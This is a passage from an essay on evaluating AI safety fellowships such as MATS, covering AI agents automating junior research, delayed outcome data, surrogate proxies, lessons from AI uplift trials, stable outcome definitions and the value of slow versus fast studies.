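Even so, the study weakens the case for a fellowship that mainly teaches people to find fixes for problems with established tests. A fellow's first project could easily be of this kind, and most new fellows have less experience than the 28 researchers. If employers can get this work done for $130, a fellow who learned to do it in 2024 may contribute much less in 2027, even in the same job, and a placement rate would not show the difference.

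The study does not show that junior researchers are useless, because people still chose the problems and the tests. Chen and colleagues also suggest that people could refine the methods the agents find. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, but the study did not test having a researcher steer them throughout. Someone who can direct ten agents well might be more valuable than a junior researcher was before.

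Much of alignment research also has no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: judging what a good score on an honesty test implies about a model that could do serious harm, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. The paper argues that on such tasks, AI agents trained on human feedback will make mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

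This is a reason to want more people with good judgement, but a new graduate may not have it. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed too. A fellowship may still be a good way to develop judgement, if fellows have time to become senior researchers. Evaluators could ask employers every year which tasks they would now give to an AI system, and report placements by type of work.

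### How late the results arrive

Suppose a fellowship runs cohorts in January and July and chooses its fellows a month ahead. It picks the January 2027 cohort in December 2026, so outcomes measured 18 months after selection are due in June 2028. By then it has run the July 2027 and January 2028 cohorts and chosen the July 2028 one. If an evaluator takes until autumn to classify everyone's careers, the programme will have finished three more cohorts before the first result arrives.

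A programme that runs three cohorts a year, as MATS does, would start four more within the 18 months. If it ran a lottery over seven cohorts to detect a smaller effect, it would collect the last outcomes three and a half years after the first draw.

A study of past applicants avoids the wait, but it describes an older programme. An evaluator starting in October 2026 could use only applicants who got their decision by April 2025, before MATS centralised its reviews and before OpenAI announced its fellowship. The result would still be useful, but the funder would have to judge how much applies to the next cohort.

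Measuring outcomes after six months would be faster, but some fellows would still be on an extension, and few would have had time to show whether they do good work. Earlier evaluations therefore rely more on proxies.

### When a proxy is good enough

Doctors have learned to be careful with proxies. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* cites a trial that tested drugs for irregular heartbeats because such heartbeats are dangerous. The drugs could correct the rhythm but also increased the number of deaths. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, its results would have supported using the drugs.

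In medicine, a proxy that can replace the true outcome in a trial is known as a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard: testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this is that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. Let D be 1 for people who did a programme and 0 for others, S the proxy, and G the person's contribution to the final goal. Then the condition is

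P(G | S, D) = P(G | S)

Once we know someone's proxy outcome, knowing whether they did the programme should not help us predict their contribution. If a fellowship uses getting a safety job as its proxy, fellows and non-fellows in such jobs should be equally likely to do valuable work.

A programme can fail this condition by affecting the goal in some other way:

effect on goal = (effect on proxy × value of each unit of the proxy) + effect by other routes

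Suppose a fellowship adds three people to the field, each worth 10 units, but takes two years of senior researchers' time that would otherwise have produced 20 units a year. The net effect is (3 × 10) − (2 × 20) = −10 units, so the field gains three people but makes less progress towards its goal than it would have without the fellowship.

A proxy can predict a goal well across a whole field, yet a programme may gain nothing by raising it. Good researchers publish more, for example, but a fellowship that required everyone to publish a blog post would increase the number of publications without making anybody a better researcher. A fellowship could also get ten people into jobs they aren't suited to, even if most people in such jobs do excellent work.

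People can even disagree about whether a proxy is good or bad, as they do about papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method makes models more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce vile text. Critics argue that this made chatbots profitable, which brought in money and sped up the development of more dangerous systems. Defenders reply that companies would have found a similar method anyway, and that researchers need models that follow instructions to study harder problems. Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, has written an essay on whether he regrets the work.

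Suppose a fellowship produces ten of these papers. An evaluator who thinks each is worth 1 unit would give the fellowship 10 units of credit, and one who thinks each does half a unit of harm would give it −5. More careful counting can't settle the disagreement, because both evaluators agree on the count. Evaluators should report such papers separately so that readers can judge their value for themselves.

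Evaluators cannot check the surrogate condition against the final goal in AI safety, because they cannot observe that goal, but they can check an early proxy against a later one. When a fellowship allocates places by lottery, they could take everyone who had a safety job six months later and see who is still in the field after three years. If 90% of the fellows in this group are still in the field, compared with 70% of the applicants who lost the lottery, the six-month figure misses part of the programme's benefit. This check is rough, because people who found a job without the fellowship may differ from those who needed it.

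### Lessons from trials of AI tools

The same problem arises in trials of AI tools, where changes happen faster. A human uplift study measures how much an AI system helps with a task by comparing participants who have access to it with participants who don't. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. They identified nine difficulties and rated only one, that the system can change during the study, as specific to language models. One interviewee found that the same model refused many more requests after an update.

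A comparison can remain valid when an update reaches every participant at once, although the result then describes a changing system. It can become invalid if some participants receive the update earlier than others. Evaluators of fellowships should therefore compare successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same cohort, who face the same job market and use the same generation of AI tools. Comparing successful applicants from 2026 with unsuccessful ones from 2024 would mix the programme's effect with two years of change.

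A comparison group that uses no AI may also be unrealistic, because most people now use some AI at work. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline shifts so gradually that nobody notices the total change. In AI safety, rejected applicants may do a little better each year as more programmes open. A fellowship's measured effect would then shrink each year, and a report that gave only the effect would not show how much both groups had improved.

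Several of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected have a counterpart for fellowships.

| Trials of AI tools | Fellowships |
|---|---|
| Keep one version of the model available throughout | Number each version of the programme and log what changed |
| State exactly which tools the comparison group has | List the other programmes open to applicants at the time |
| Let people admit to using forbidden tools without penalty | Ask rejected applicants what similar training they have had |
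| Use staggered product launches as natural experiments | Introduce a change at one office before another |
| Block the comparison group's access to AI | No counterpart, as rejected applicants can go where they like |

Keeping a fellowship unchanged for three years would make it easier to study but would probably make the fellowship worse, so it is better to let it change and log each change. Introducing a change at one office before another is informative only if logistics decide which office goes first. If the keenest staff volunteer to go first, their office might have improved anyway. With only two offices, a local problem such as bad housing could also be mistaken for an effect of the change.

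These remedies are experts' proposals, and the interviews did not test how well they work. Paskov and colleagues invited 53 people to take part, but only one participant came from an AI company. They recommend basing important decisions on several studies with different designs, which is also good advice for funders of fellowships.

### Keeping results comparable

The dated outcome definitions that the audit recommends are the easiest precaution, but they have to be precise. "Working in AI safety" is too vague. A better definition would be paid, full-time work whose main purpose is to reduce large-scale harm from AI, judged from a job description 18 months after the admission decision. It should also specify how to classify some hard cases, such as the MATS alumnus who worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

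Evaluators who fix a definition can still change it later. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects from MATS, AI Safety Camp and two other programmes and labelled them by research theme. Repeating this every year would help evaluators notice when the field had changed enough to need a new definition. They should then classify every cohort under both the old and new definitions, as in this invented example.

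| Cohort | In the field, 2024 definition | In the field, 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60% | 72% |
| 2026 | 58% | 75% |

A programme that measured each cohort by the definition in use at the time would report a rise from 60% to 75%. Under either definition alone, the change is only two or three percentage points. To apply one definition to every cohort, staff need to keep the original job descriptions, because outcomes recorded only as "yes" or "no" can't be reclassified.

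Evaluators can also update their estimate after every cohort instead of waiting for a final report. With 60 lottery winners and 60 losers in each cohort, averaging six cohorts equally reduces the standard error from about 9 percentage points to 3.7. If the programme has been changing, recent cohorts should get more weight. Halving the weight for each earlier cohort gives a standard error of 5.3 points, so the estimate is more current but less precise. Publishing both estimates would let readers see whether the programme seems to be improving.

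Developmental evaluation may be more useful for a programme that changes constantly. Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluator, proposed it in the 1990s for projects whose staff are still working out what to do. The evaluator joins the team, helps turn each proposed change into a question, and reports back within days or weeks. If a fellowship wanted to replace lectures with project work, the evaluator might ask staff what they expected this to improve, try the change with half the groups, and record the result and the decision.

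The drawback is a loss of independence, because an evaluator who helped to design the new timetable will not want to report that it failed. A programme could use a developmental evaluator for its day-to-day decisions and have someone else estimate its impact. The second evaluator could use the first's log to see which cohorts had received which version.

### Whether there is time to evaluate

The objection to randomising MATS, that there may be only a few years left, applies to any slow evaluation. One commenter on the audit objected to evaluation more generally, arguing that the programmes plainly work and should instead spend the money on a talented manager with a short-term target.

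The placement rate is a proxy, and rewarding someone for raising it makes it less reliable. A manager whose bonus depended on placements could raise the rate by admitting people who already had job offers. Whether the programmes plainly work is also the question in dispute.

The argument about time is more serious. Suppose a funder spends $5 million a year on a fellowship and expects to face this choice each year for another four years. It thinks the fellowship has a 70% chance of being good, with benefits it values at $8 million a year, and a 30% chance of being weak, with benefits of $3 million a year. The best alternative would produce $5 million a year. Without more evidence, the funder should keep funding the fellowship, because its expected benefit is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = $6.5 million a year, which is more than the alternative would produce.

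A study costs $500,000. It would correctly give a weak fellowship a bad result 80% of the time, and would wrongly give a good one a bad result 10% of the time. After a bad result the funder would switch to the alternative, gaining $2 million a year if the fellowship was weak and losing $3 million if it was good. The expected gain for each year in which the funder can act on the result is

0.3 × 0.8 × $2 million − 0.7 × 0.1 × $3 million = $270,000

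| Results arrive after | Years left to use them | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | $810,000 | +$310,000 |
| 2 years | 2 | $540,000 | +$40,000 |
| 3 years | 1 | $270,000 | −$230,000 |

The same study is worth its cost if its results come in one year, but not if they take three. If there were also a 25% chance that the programme would change too much for the results to apply, the one-year study would still gain about $610,000 and pay for itself, but the two-year study no longer would.

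The answer depends heavily on how long the funder expects its choices to matter. If they will matter for ten years instead of four, even the three-year study would gain $1.9 million. If the study is published and a second funder uses it for a similar decision, the gain would double, which would be just enough to justify the three-year study. But if the funder would renew the grant whatever the results, even a quick study is worth nothing to it.

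Short timelines are therefore a good argument against slow studies, but not against evaluation in general. The audit's author similarly replied to MATS that looking up past applicants doesn't disrupt any cohort or require mentors to take fellows they did not choose. If the programmes shared their records, that work might take a few months, and the funder could use the results for most of the four years.
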